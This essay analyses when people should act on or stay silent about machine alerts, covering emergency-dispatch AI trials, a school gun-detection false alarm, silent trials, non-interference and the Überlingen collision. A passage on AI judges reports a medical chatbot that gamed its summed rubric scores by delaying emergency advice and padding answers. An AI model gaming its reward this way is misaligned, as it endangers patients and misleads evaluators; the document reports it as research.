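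The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from alerts. The researchers had planned for 356 arrests in each group, to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. By a standard calculation, their results are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of nearly 7 points. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without visible alerts, so what they learned from the alerts may have improved their handling of calls where the alert was hidden. They had already recognised about nine in ten of these arrests without help, which left little room for improvement.

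Most of the alerts could not have changed which vehicles went out. Dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests themselves. The software also raised 4,283 false alarms across the two groups (about 82% of the alerts), but in nearly two-thirds of them the patient got the full cardiac-arrest response anyway. If the dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses to people who were not in arrest. Only about 3% of the alerts that would have changed the response were right.

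Whether obeying the software would have been worthwhile depends on how a city values those two numbers. It would have led to about 28 needless full responses for each additional arrest recognised. Since quick CPR instructions can save a life, and the extra journeys would have increased the service's emergency dispatches by only 2.7%, a city with ambulances to spare might accept them. In a city without spare ambulances, one of those 28 journeys might take an ambulance from somebody else who is dying. The break-even rule gives different answers in the two cities because *H* differs, even though the software is equally accurate in both.

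Dispatchers can also respond to an alert without following it, for example by asking about breathing. The question takes a few seconds, so *H* is small and an 18% chance of an arrest is more than enough to justify asking it. The trial's protocol connected the alert to a full emergency response, and dispatchers may have ignored correct alerts because that response was too drastic when alerts were so often wrong. Blomberg and colleagues blame low compliance and call for more training, but they also say the software needs better specificity.

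### What later studies add

The software in the trial is now old, so its error rates are a poor guide to what a city could buy today, but researchers have done little since then to test newer systems on live calls. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed work published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18 studies. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement in dispatch. Eleven others developed models and tested them on past data. None of these tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether the model's probabilities were calibrated, so a dispatcher could not safely use those probabilities in the break-even rule.

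A test on past data can make a model's flags look more reliable than they would be in live use. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) combined recordings of emergency calls in Bergen, Norway, with patients' hospital records and prescriptions. When their model predicted a stroke, it was right 54.1% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately included many stroke calls, which made up 23% of the test, and they warn that this probably inflates the figure. Bergen has roughly 650 diagnosed strokes a year and about 56,000 emergency calls, so the real share is nearer 1%. At that share, with the same sensitivity (80.6%) and specificity (79.6%), only about 4% of the model's stroke flags would be right.

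Iversen and colleagues also tested the model on cases that human operators had got wrong. It detected 9 of the 14 strokes they had missed and correctly ruled out a stroke in 9 of their 41 false alarms. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a second reader may be most useful when the first is wrong.

Their paper also shows that judging operators only by the codes they select overstates how many strokes they miss. By that measure, Norwegian operators recognise 63.4% of strokes, but the figure rises to 76.8% when the method also considers what they suspected. More than a third of the apparent misses were therefore wrong labels entered by people who had understood the call. When a supervisor sees "fall" on a colleague's screen, the colleague may already suspect a stroke, in which case correcting the label would tell them nothing new.

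### Diagnosis in the first minutes

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to estimate how quickly people can work out what is going wrong. The best-known figures are in NUREG/CR-1278, a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. Its standard estimates give the chance that a control-room team has still not diagnosed an abnormal event at various times after the alarms begin.

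| Minutes after the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.01% |

A more pessimistic set of estimates, for rough first analyses, puts the chance of failure at 50% after ten minutes. Both sets rest mainly on expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann often gave them margins of a factor of ten in either direction. Both also describe teams dealing with a complicated plant, whereas a dispatcher listening to one caller has a simpler problem. In Copenhagen, recognising a cardiac arrest took 1.7 minutes on average. The exact percentages therefore do not apply to emergency calls, but the handbook's warning against relying on anybody's diagnosis in the first minute or so probably does.

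Results from emergency calls support that caution. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests, and nearly half of the calls they treated as arrests were something else. Iversen and colleagues cite a study of Oslo's emergency centre in which only 16% of suspected strokes turned out to be strokes. These dispatchers were trained and used established questions. Some of their false alarms are deliberate, since a service that would rather send an unnecessary ambulance than miss a stroke will accept many false alarms.

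Experiments on time pressure are less consistent. In 2016 ALQahtani and colleagues reported that hospital residents who were told they were falling behind schedule made about 37% more errors in diagnosing written cases than residents who were not. But in a 2014 trial by Norman and colleagues, residents told to work quickly were right about 45% of the time, almost exactly as often as those told to be careful and thorough. Norman's residents could still slow down for a hard case, which may explain the difference. Working quickly seems to do less harm than feeling hurried. A supervisor who recognises an arrest at once because she has heard a hundred of them can therefore trust her judgement more than one who decides quickly because the next call is waiting.

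Emergencies often rush people in this way. When two aircraft were about to collide over Überlingen in 2002, the controller had less than a minute to notice the problem and deal with it.

More time improves a diagnosis but makes it less useful, and the break-even rule can help decide when to wait. Suppose the supervisor is 60% sure of an arrest and is considering sending the second crew. Flagging at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 − 0.5 = 3.9 points. She could first ask whether the man is breathing normally and, if the answer settled the matter, send the crew only to an arrest. If the delay reduced the benefit to a patient in arrest by 1 point, asking first would be worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.5 = 4.9 points, so she should ask. If it reduced the benefit by 3 points, asking would be worth only 3.7, so she should flag at once. Callers often mistake gasping for normal breathing, so real answers are less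 decisive, which strengthens the case for flagging at once when delay is very harmful.

### Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three people corrected a machine's false alarm within two minutes, and armed police came anyway.

The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a security company, to search their camera images for guns. Omnilert's staff review any alert above a set threshold before passing it on (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update*, 2025).

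On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice. He had a packet of crisps. The software flagged him as a possible gunman with 90% confidence, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, and a reviewer at Omnilert approved the alert. The times below come from the school district, except the 7.21 dispatch time, which comes from the lawsuit.

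| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 | Dispatchers send officers |
| 7.23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the pupils to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Early reports mentioned only Allen, but the four allege in their lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, that the police handcuffed all of them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

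Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal had reported an alert that was already cancelled. According to the Banner's report on the findings, she opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Anyone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the text announcing the cancellation, and the principal told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds. However, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the pupils' lawsuit says that she overrode the cancellation, which would mean that she knew about it.

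If the inspector general is right, the cancellation was correct but did not change the outcome. The people who made it had the authority to do so, were right about the picture, and finished about 15 minutes before anyone sent the police. If they had never looked at the alert, the principal would presumably still have made her call at 7.17. Cancelling the alert did make a difference compared with validating it, which would have brought the police sooner. But the cancellation changed the alert's status in Omnilert's system, and by then the decision to send officers no longer depended on that system but on the principal, who had the picture on her phone. A correction can change an outcome only if it reaches everyone still relying on the old reading before they act.

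The alert also seemed more reliable as it passed from one person to the next. It began as a software match that needed checking, then became a report from the head of a school when the principal passed it on. By the time officers arrived, they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Kelleher's report, *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, quotes Len Kamdang, a lawyer for one of the pupils, as saying the case is about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That fits the Omnilert reviewer and perhaps the officers, who, Kamdang says, all had a photograph of a boy holding a bag of crisps. It fits the principal less well, because she examined the picture herself and came to the wrong conclusion.

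Given what she knew, her call was not obviously unreasonable, because a missed gun in a school can lead to many deaths. But according to The Banner, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to call the police. At a 1% chance of a real threat, the break-even rule justifies a call only if catching a gunman is worth at least 99 times the harm of sending armed police to an innocent teenager. Many people would accept that ratio if calling the police were the only option, but she also had the less harmful option of speaking to the safety office first. The Banner reports that she did try to contact safety staff at some point. If she had reached them before 7.17, she would have learned that three people had already reviewed the picture and rejected it.

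A confidence rating of 90% can easily mislead someone in her position. It measures how strongly an image matches what the software has learned to treat as a gun, and is a poor guide to how often such alerts turn out to be real. The figure of under 1% is a better guide, although it isn't a positive predictive value. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes the other 99% as false positives, but some of those alerts could have shown a real weapon that did not need a police response, such as an officer's own.

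Omnilert defends its low threshold by saying that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Its software did miss one nine months earlier. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a fellow pupil, wounded another and then shot himself. The software was running, but the gun was never visible to the cameras it monitored, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). A lower threshold, which brings more false alarms, would not have helped, because it prevents only misses in which the gun is on camera and the software is unsure about it.

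Adding human reviewers does not reliably remove false alarms. At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewer passed an image that the district's staff rejected within two minutes. At a middle school in Florida, a rival company's software flagged a clarinet as a gun, its human analysts apparently missed the mistake, and the school went into lockdown, as Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. A person standing near the clarinettist could have recognised the instrument at a glance, but reviewers who see the same blurred picture as the software, already labelled as a possible gun, are likely to repeat some of its errors.

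The harm at Kenwood could have been much worse. According to WSVN, one officer thanked the pupils for not running away, which he said would have been "a real problem". Any estimate of *H* for such an alert has to include the small chance that a frightened teenager runs and an officer shoots him, as well as the fear and humiliation of an ordinary search.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff replace text messages with Omnilert's app, where everyone sees an alert in the same form. Both changes would reduce the number of people who might act on an old reading. The district has since told administrators to take any concerns directly to its safety or schools directors. It could also have the software replace the picture with the word "cancelled" when someone opens an old alert, so that nobody could examine the image without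 seeing the correction.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. The same people automatically received notice of the cancellation, but officers arrived with guns drawn 17 minutes later. The pupils' lawyer, Lon Engel, has asked why none of the ten told the officers that the object was a bag of crisps.

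## Read-only access and the observer who stays silent

Everyone who received the Kenwood alert was able to act on it. A city can instead give people read-only access, which ordinarily means that they can see a system's data and readings but not alter them. But people can affect a system without altering its data, so a city that wants to be sure its observers have no effect needs a stricter definition.

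### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied one for machines that several users share. Observers satisfy *non-interference* if nothing they do affects what the other users see. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with the observers' commands deleted. If out(*u*, *w*) is what user *u* sees after *w*, then non-interference requires that

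out(*u*, *w*) = out(*u*, *P*(*w*))

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* who is not an observer. A program can count as a user, so the rule can protect the dispatch software as well as the dispatchers.

Suppose that a caller reports a collapse, a researcher opens the record, the system labels the call "fall, unconscious", the researcher types a note in his own file, and the system sends an ambulance. The test is to delete the researcher's two actions and run the rest again. The label, the ambulance and everything on the dispatchers' screens must stay the same. Deleting his actions must also make no difference in any other sequence of events, including those in which he is careless or malicious, so one evening on which he changed nothing proves very little.

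Non-interference is much stricter than outcome-neutrality. If the supervisor changes the label from "fall" to "cardiac arrest" and the patient's care stays the same, her correction is outcome-neutral but still interferes, because her colleagues now see a different label.

Nobody can test every sequence. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that lets engineers check single steps instead. Call two states of the machine *alike* if the dispatch software cannot tell them apart. Engineers then have to show three things:

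- The software gets the same output in any two states that are alike.
- If two states are alike, they remain alike after the same command.
- An observer's command always leaves the machine in a state like the one before it.

If all three hold, no sequence of observers' commands can affect the software, however long it is.

Rushby also warns that designers can follow a rule about permissions while defeating its purpose. Suppose the researcher cannot write in the label field, but opening a record locks it for everyone else. The supervisor then cannot correct the label until the researcher closes the window.

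A researcher with no write permission can still speak to the supervisor. Whether that counts as interference depends on what "the system" includes. Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to cover manual systems too, so a city could define the system as the whole dispatch centre, including its staff, and speaking to the supervisor would then be interference. Rushby's report is mainly about policies that allow influence only along certain routes, and a city could adopt one that lets the researcher affect dispatch only through the supervisor. Read-only access blocks the researcher's direct route to the software, while a duty of silence also blocks the route through the supervisor.

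### How engineers build it

Engineers can enforce read-only access with hardware. A *data diode* is a one-way link, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at the system's end and only a receiver at the observer's end, so the observer can't send commands back. A cheaper method is to withhold write permission in software, which works as long as the permissions are configured correctly.

Observers' notes need separate storage. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that three institutions have used to test a model on live pathology slides without showing doctors its predictions. The software finds new slides in the laboratory's systems, runs the model on them, and keeps the results in its own database, which has a read-only display. Staff can later link outside information to a completed run, and the stored records show what they added. A dispatch centre could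 store a researcher's note ("probable cardiac arrest, 20:14:40") in the same way. After the crew had handed over the patient, developers could add the note to the call record beside the original label.

A copied data feed can lag behind events. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, measured the delay in a feed they had built for a children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The median was 4.6 seconds, but a tenth of the messages took more than a minute. An observer who thinks that nobody has noticed a dying patient may be looking at outdated data.

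### How watching can change what happens

Watching a system can slow it down. If a researcher's searches run on the same database as the dispatch software, a large search could delay an ambulance without changing any records. *Non-Interference*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, defines interfering as doing anything that has an effect visible to someone else, which would include such a delay. Giving observers a separate copy of the data avoids the problem.

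People may also behave differently when they are measured. According to *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, people are more active when wearing a pedometer they can read than a sealed one they have been told is a posture monitor. Dispatchers who know that a researcher is listening might ask about breathing more carefully. Their callers would benefit, but the researcher would not learn how the dispatchers work when nobody is listening. A data diode cannot prevent this, because the staff are reacting rather than the software.

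An observer's scores can also change a system long after the call. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for *AI judges*, models that grade another AI system's output against written criteria. Medical AI now produces more text than clinicians can review, so developers use judges to check it. The paper distinguishes three roles for judges, which can overlap.

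| Role of the judge | In a hospital | In a dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|
| Observe or inform | Its scores appear beside notes that a clinician is already reviewing | Its scores go into a monthly report on how many labels were right |
| Shape or select | Its scores determine which notes clinicians review, or which version goes live | Its scores determine which calls a supervisor checks |
| Supply labels or rewards | Its scores train the model that writes the notes | Its scores train the next version of the software |

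A judge leaves the system unchanged only if it just observes or informs. If it picks the cases for review, it shapes care even when clinicians decide on every repair. If a team compares two versions and keeps the one the judge scores better, the judge becomes part of the intervention, even if the team never intended that.

Using a judge's scores to choose between versions of a system can pass the judge's blind spots on to that system. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if his chest pain returns, and an AI scribe leaves this out of the note. In tests of eight designs, judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. If the team keeps whichever version of the scribe the judge scores highest, such omissions may become more common, even though the judge never edits a note.

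Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe a study in which developers trained a medical chatbot on the sum of its scores for separate criteria. The chatbot could delay telling someone to call the emergency services and make up the lost points with extra advice. On criteria not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. The study did not measure harm to patients.

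Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent assessors compare the changed system with the old one on cases not used in development, without knowing which system produced which answer. But if developers use the results to make further changes, those cases are no longer independent either. Whether an observer interferes therefore depends on the period considered, since a researcher who scores labels may have no effect on tonight's caller but a large effect on callers next year.

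### Silent trials

Medical researchers use read-only access in a *silent trial*, which runs a system on live cases while hiding its output from the people making the decisions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, say that hospitals can use such trials to test accuracy, choose alarm thresholds and see whether a system fits their routines without affecting care.

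Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model for infants with swollen kidneys at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Some of these infants recover on their own, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model was meant to use ultrasound images to tell the two groups apart, so that fewer children would need invasive tests. The main measure of its performance was the *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

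| Test | Kidneys | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original images | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after repair | 523 | 0.84–0.85 | 98–99% | 26–32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91–0.92 | 97–99% | 52–54% |

In its first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. Doctors who trusted it could have put many healthy infants through painful tests.

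The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main fault was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team resaved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. That figure comes from the same kidneys they had used to find the fault, so the second silent trial is better evidence that the repair worked. Even then, by the method used earlier for positive predictive value, only about one in five of the model's warnings was right.

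Hiding the predictions from surgeons also kept them from biasing the measurement of the model's accuracy. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. If surgeons had seen a high score, they might have operated because of it, and the operation would then have counted as a correct prediction.

Researchers have no agreed way to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which covers 75 evaluations published from 2015 to 2025, found no formal guidelines. Most of the evaluations reported technical measures such as the AUC, and far fewer checked the system's output against the patients' actual conditions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a consortium is writing guidance and that its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become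 mandatory.

### An observer who sees a patient in danger

A researcher is watching the dispatch centre during a silent trial and has agreed not to speak to the staff about calls. A dispatcher decides that a man who collapsed has only fainted, and she sends an ordinary ambulance. The software, whose output is hidden from her, labels the call a cardiac arrest.

In the original emergency call, the researcher could stay silent without harming the patient, because the fastest ambulance was already on its way. Here the patient might die if the researcher says nothing, and speaking would take a few seconds. This looks like a case of easy rescue, similar to Singer's child in the pond. Scanlon defends a similar principle, that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so would take only a slight or moderate sacrifice. The researcher's promise to the people running the trial doesn't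 release him from that duty, because the patient never agreed to let it count against him.

An observer may stay silent because the system is unproven. This can be a strong reason, since an observer who spoke up at every warning in the kidney model's first silent trial would have done so for all 523 kidneys. But an unproven system can still be right, and hospitals already act on systems with little evidence behind them. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States by late 2025. A hospital that uses such devices every day needs a better reason to ignore a warning about a dying patient than that the system is unproven.

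The objection also applies only to what the researcher learns from the software. If he hears the man gasping, he has evidence of his own and should tell the dispatcher, as any visitor should.

The observer also stays silent because speaking would spoil the test. If the observer speaks and the staff prevent a death, a correct prediction that the patient would die looks like a false alarm. Tonekaboni and colleagues face a similar problem, because some of their model's apparent false alarms may be emergencies that clinicians noticed and prevented. In a trial that compares patients with and without alerts, rescuing patients whose alerts are hidden makes the two groups more alike and can conceal a real benefit of the alerts.

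One interruption does the trial very little damage, but if the observer spoke up at every alert, no comparison group would be left. Likewise, in Glover's example of the plates of beans, taking a single bean does not empty a plate. The objection therefore supports limiting how often observers speak, but not requiring silence in every case.

Invented numbers can illustrate where that limit might fall. Suppose that a clear result from the trial would save ten lives, and that each interruption reduces the chance of getting one by 0.1 percentage points. An interruption therefore means 0.01 fewer lives saved on average. Suppose also that prompt recognition raises the chance of surviving an arrest by ten percentage points. If the researcher has only an alert like those in Copenhagen that would have changed the response, about 3% of which were right, speaking saves about 0.003 lives on average, which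 is less than the 0.01 lost by interrupting the trial. If he also hears gasping and is 80% sure of an arrest, speaking saves 0.08 lives. On these figures, he should speak when he is more than 10% sure of an arrest.

A contractualist would object to weighing a man's life against a small change in a trial's chance of success. The man could reasonably reject a rule that let the researcher hear him dying and say nothing for the sake of better statistics. It is less clear that he could reasonably reject a rule against acting on an alert alone, because that rule would leave him no worse off than if the city had never installed the software.

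Similar questions arise when researchers look for signs of awareness in patients who do not respond. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* makes a strong case for telling families and clinicians about such results even when they are inconclusive, provided researchers explain them properly. The arguments against disclosure are that it could compromise the study, cause confusion, or create false hope or despair. But a dispatcher in the middle of a call has time for about one sentence of explanation, far less than the hour a researcher can spend explaining an uncertain scan to a family.

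### The hidden alerts in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen trial, which hid some alerts from dispatchers, is a real case of deliberate silence. If a researcher had been able to see the hidden alerts as they came in, he would have seen one for each of the 32 patients whose arrests the dispatchers missed, but also more than 2,000 false alarms.

Showing the alerts brought no significant gain. This weakens the claim that many people died because the alerts were hidden, but it does not show that hiding them was harmless. If the small difference between the groups was real, showing all the hidden alerts would have led dispatchers to recognise about nine more cardiac arrests.

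A spoken warning from a researcher might also have worked better than an alert on a screen, though the trial did not test this. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests even with the alert displayed, but they might have paid more attention if a colleague who rarely spoke had said, "Ask again whether he's breathing normally."

Whether it was right to hide the alerts depends on what the researchers knew beforehand. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by *clinical equipoise*, real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The alerts were often wrong and could have distracted dispatchers or tied up ambulances, so there was good reason to be uncertain. If the researchers had already had strong evidence that the alerts saved lives, the disappointing result would not have excused hiding half of them, just as the absence of a child in the road does not excuse Nagel's truck driver for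 neglecting his brakes.

### Rules for breaking silence

The dilemma disappears if nobody sees the output until the emergency is over. A computer can store the predictions and release them the next day, which is enough to measure accuracy. Some people will call this wilful blindness, and they are right if the organisers already have good evidence that the system saves lives. Otherwise, the organisers take nothing from the patients by not looking at the predictions.

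Some trials need a person to watch live. In the Toronto intensive care unit, Tonekaboni and colleagues planned for medical trainees with no responsibility for the patients' care during the study to do the following at the bedside:

1. Scan a code to open the patient's record.
2. Estimate the patient's risk before seeing the model's prediction.
3. Reveal the prediction and correct it if it looks wrong.
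4. Type the reasons for the correction.

The protocol's main text has no rule for a trainee who is convinced by the prediction that a child is about to collapse. She would presumably call for help, as she would on any other day. But if one trainee calls for help whenever the predicted risk is high and another never does, the children's safety depends on who is on duty, and the researchers cannot tell how much the trial has affected care.

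It would be better to decide in advance when an observer should speak. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* recommends that researchers who withhold information from participants plan how to limit harm and disclose the information as soon as possible. In a dispatch centre, the rule might be that an observer must speak if he believes someone may die within minutes, has some evidence besides the software's output, and sees no sign that the staff have noticed. He would speak to the dispatcher rather than touch the system, and suggest a question rather than reveal the prediction. The trial's records would show the prediction, the time and what he said, so that statisticians could analyse the results with and without that patient.

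Such a rule spares the observer from weighing a life against a trial in a few seconds, and the statisticians can allow for some interruptions when they decide how many patients to include. But dispatchers who know that someone will speak up may become less careful, and the trial results would then reflect a safeguard that the centre will lose when the researchers leave. No list of conditions will cover every emergency, so the rule should specify when an observer must speak without forbidding him to speak at other times.

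An observer who follows one call at a time cannot tell whether patients whose alerts are hidden are dying more often. Large drug trials have an independent committee that reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early, and a trial of emergency alerts needs one too.

### Withholding predictions from a comparison group

Hospitals may also have a reason to hide a system's predictions after it has been shown to work. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of emergency hospital admission. Their doctors see the scores and give them extra care, and only 20 are admitted. If developers retrain the model on these patients, it will give similar patients a 20% risk. Doctors who see the lower score may then stop giving the extra care, and admissions will rise again. This effect of predictions on later training data is called *performative prediction*.

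One remedy is a *hold-out set*, a group of patients whose doctors do not receive the scores, so that developers can retrain the model on people whose care it has not influenced. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that clinical equipoise cannot justify withholding the scores, because patients in the hold-out set lose something of known value if the scores help, and the hospital has no reason to use the model if they do not. A silent trial of a new system, by contrast, takes nothing away from anyone's usual care.

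Asking for consent does not solve the problem. Volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Choosing patients at random avoids that bias but leaves people without a score they would probably have wanted. Choosing whole hospitals at random gives patients in the same hospital the same care, but it creates differences between areas. Consent is harder still in emergencies, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot give it. According to *Ethical aspects of sudden cardiac arrest research using observational data*, insisting on consent would also bias the research.

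Chislett and colleagues compare two models. One estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need an emergency admission within a year. Family doctors get new scores every month and consider them alongside much other information, so hiding some scores would probably do little immediate harm. The researchers think doing so could be defensible even without consent. The other model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients every 15 minutes. Hiding those warnings could kill someone, and the researchers consider it a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

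Alerts about cardiac arrest are much closer to the sepsis warnings, since minutes matter and the patient cannot speak for himself. Once a city has good evidence that showing its alerts saves lives, it should not hide them from some callers to keep its training data clean. It also has less need to hide them, because the dispatch software identifies something that has already happened, while the Scottish model predicts something that doctors may be able to prevent. Prompt CPR may save the man in the kitchen, but his heart had still stopped when the call came in, and developers can use that fact to train the next version.

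## A rule against intervening: aircraft collision warnings

Unlike a researcher in a silent trial, who keeps quiet to protect the trial, an air traffic controller sometimes has to keep quiet to protect the people in danger. When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system orders the crew to climb or descend, the controller who normally directs that aircraft must not try to change its path until the conflict is over. This applies even if the controller thinks the system has misread the situation.

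### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. From the replies it works out where each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study from the American aviation regulator, describes what happens above 20,000 feet:

1. TCAS predicts when each nearby aircraft will be closest.
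2. With 48 seconds left, it issues a *traffic advisory*, and a recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic". The crew look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre.
3. With 35 seconds left, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an order to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".
4. The crew obey at once, without asking the controller, and report the manoeuvre when they have time.
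5. TCAS keeps checking, and can order a faster climb or descent or reverse the direction.

Authority over the aircraft therefore shifts when the system issues a resolution advisory, which allows the pilots to deviate from the controller's instructions. Until then they must obey the controller, even after a traffic advisory, according to an ACAS II Bulletin (2016).

TCAS can wrongly predict a collision because its calculations don't include controllers' clearances or pilots' intentions, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. Suppose a controller has cleared an aircraft to climb to 31,000 feet, where it will level off 1,000 feet below another. If the lower aircraft climbs fast, TCAS may predict a collision and order the higher one to climb too. The controller knows the lower aircraft is about to level off, but once the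 higher aircraft's crew report the order, he has to let them carry it out.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany, where controllers in Zurich managed the airspace.

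The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes a Zurich control room with few working safeguards. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict warning, which would have appeared two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told the controller it was off. The main telephone lines were down and the backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus on its way to another airport.

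| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
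| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is at its 2 o'clock |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

When the controller first spoke, TCAS had not yet issued an order for him to contradict. The BFU found that his instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Switzerland, in a statement published with the BFU's report, pointed to a simulation in which the first TCAS orders kept the aircraft safely apart when both crews followed them. The controller's instruction and the TCAS orders were each enough to save everyone, as each bullet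 was enough to kill in Parfit's example of the two gunmen, but the combination was fatal.

The controller's repeated instruction may have mattered more than he could have known. Thirty seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped steepening. A second later the controller began to repeat his instruction because nobody had acknowledged it. Two seconds after that, the pilot pushed the column forward again and the aircraft descended faster. Learmount, reporting for Flight International, suggests that the repetition may have confirmed the crew's decision. Telling someone to carry on leaves the outcome unchanged only if they would have carried on anyway, and nobody can say whether the pilot would otherwise have climbed. From the ground, though, it must have seemed that the repetition could change nothing, since the aircraft was already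 descending.

The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead and to the right, when it was ahead and to the left, at their 10 o'clock. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he gave the Boeing's altitude as 36,000 feet when it had already descended about 400 feet. The BFU says that the wrong position temporarily unsettled the crew, but does not list it among the causes. Russia disagreed, arguing in its published statement that the crew could not follow TCAS because they were by then at 35,500 feet and had heard of traffic above them. But the Tupolev reached that height nearly 20 seconds after the first TCAS order to climb, so this cannot explain why the crew initially disobeyed it.

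The BFU named two immediate causes: controllers noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS had ordered them to climb. It also blamed managers who had left workstations unstaffed at night, and rules about TCAS that were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying controllers and keeping a visual lookout as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but the operator's instructions elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as "a backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing's crew had trained on clearer American guidance. The FAA concludes that each crew followed the procedures it had learned.

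### What the rule requires

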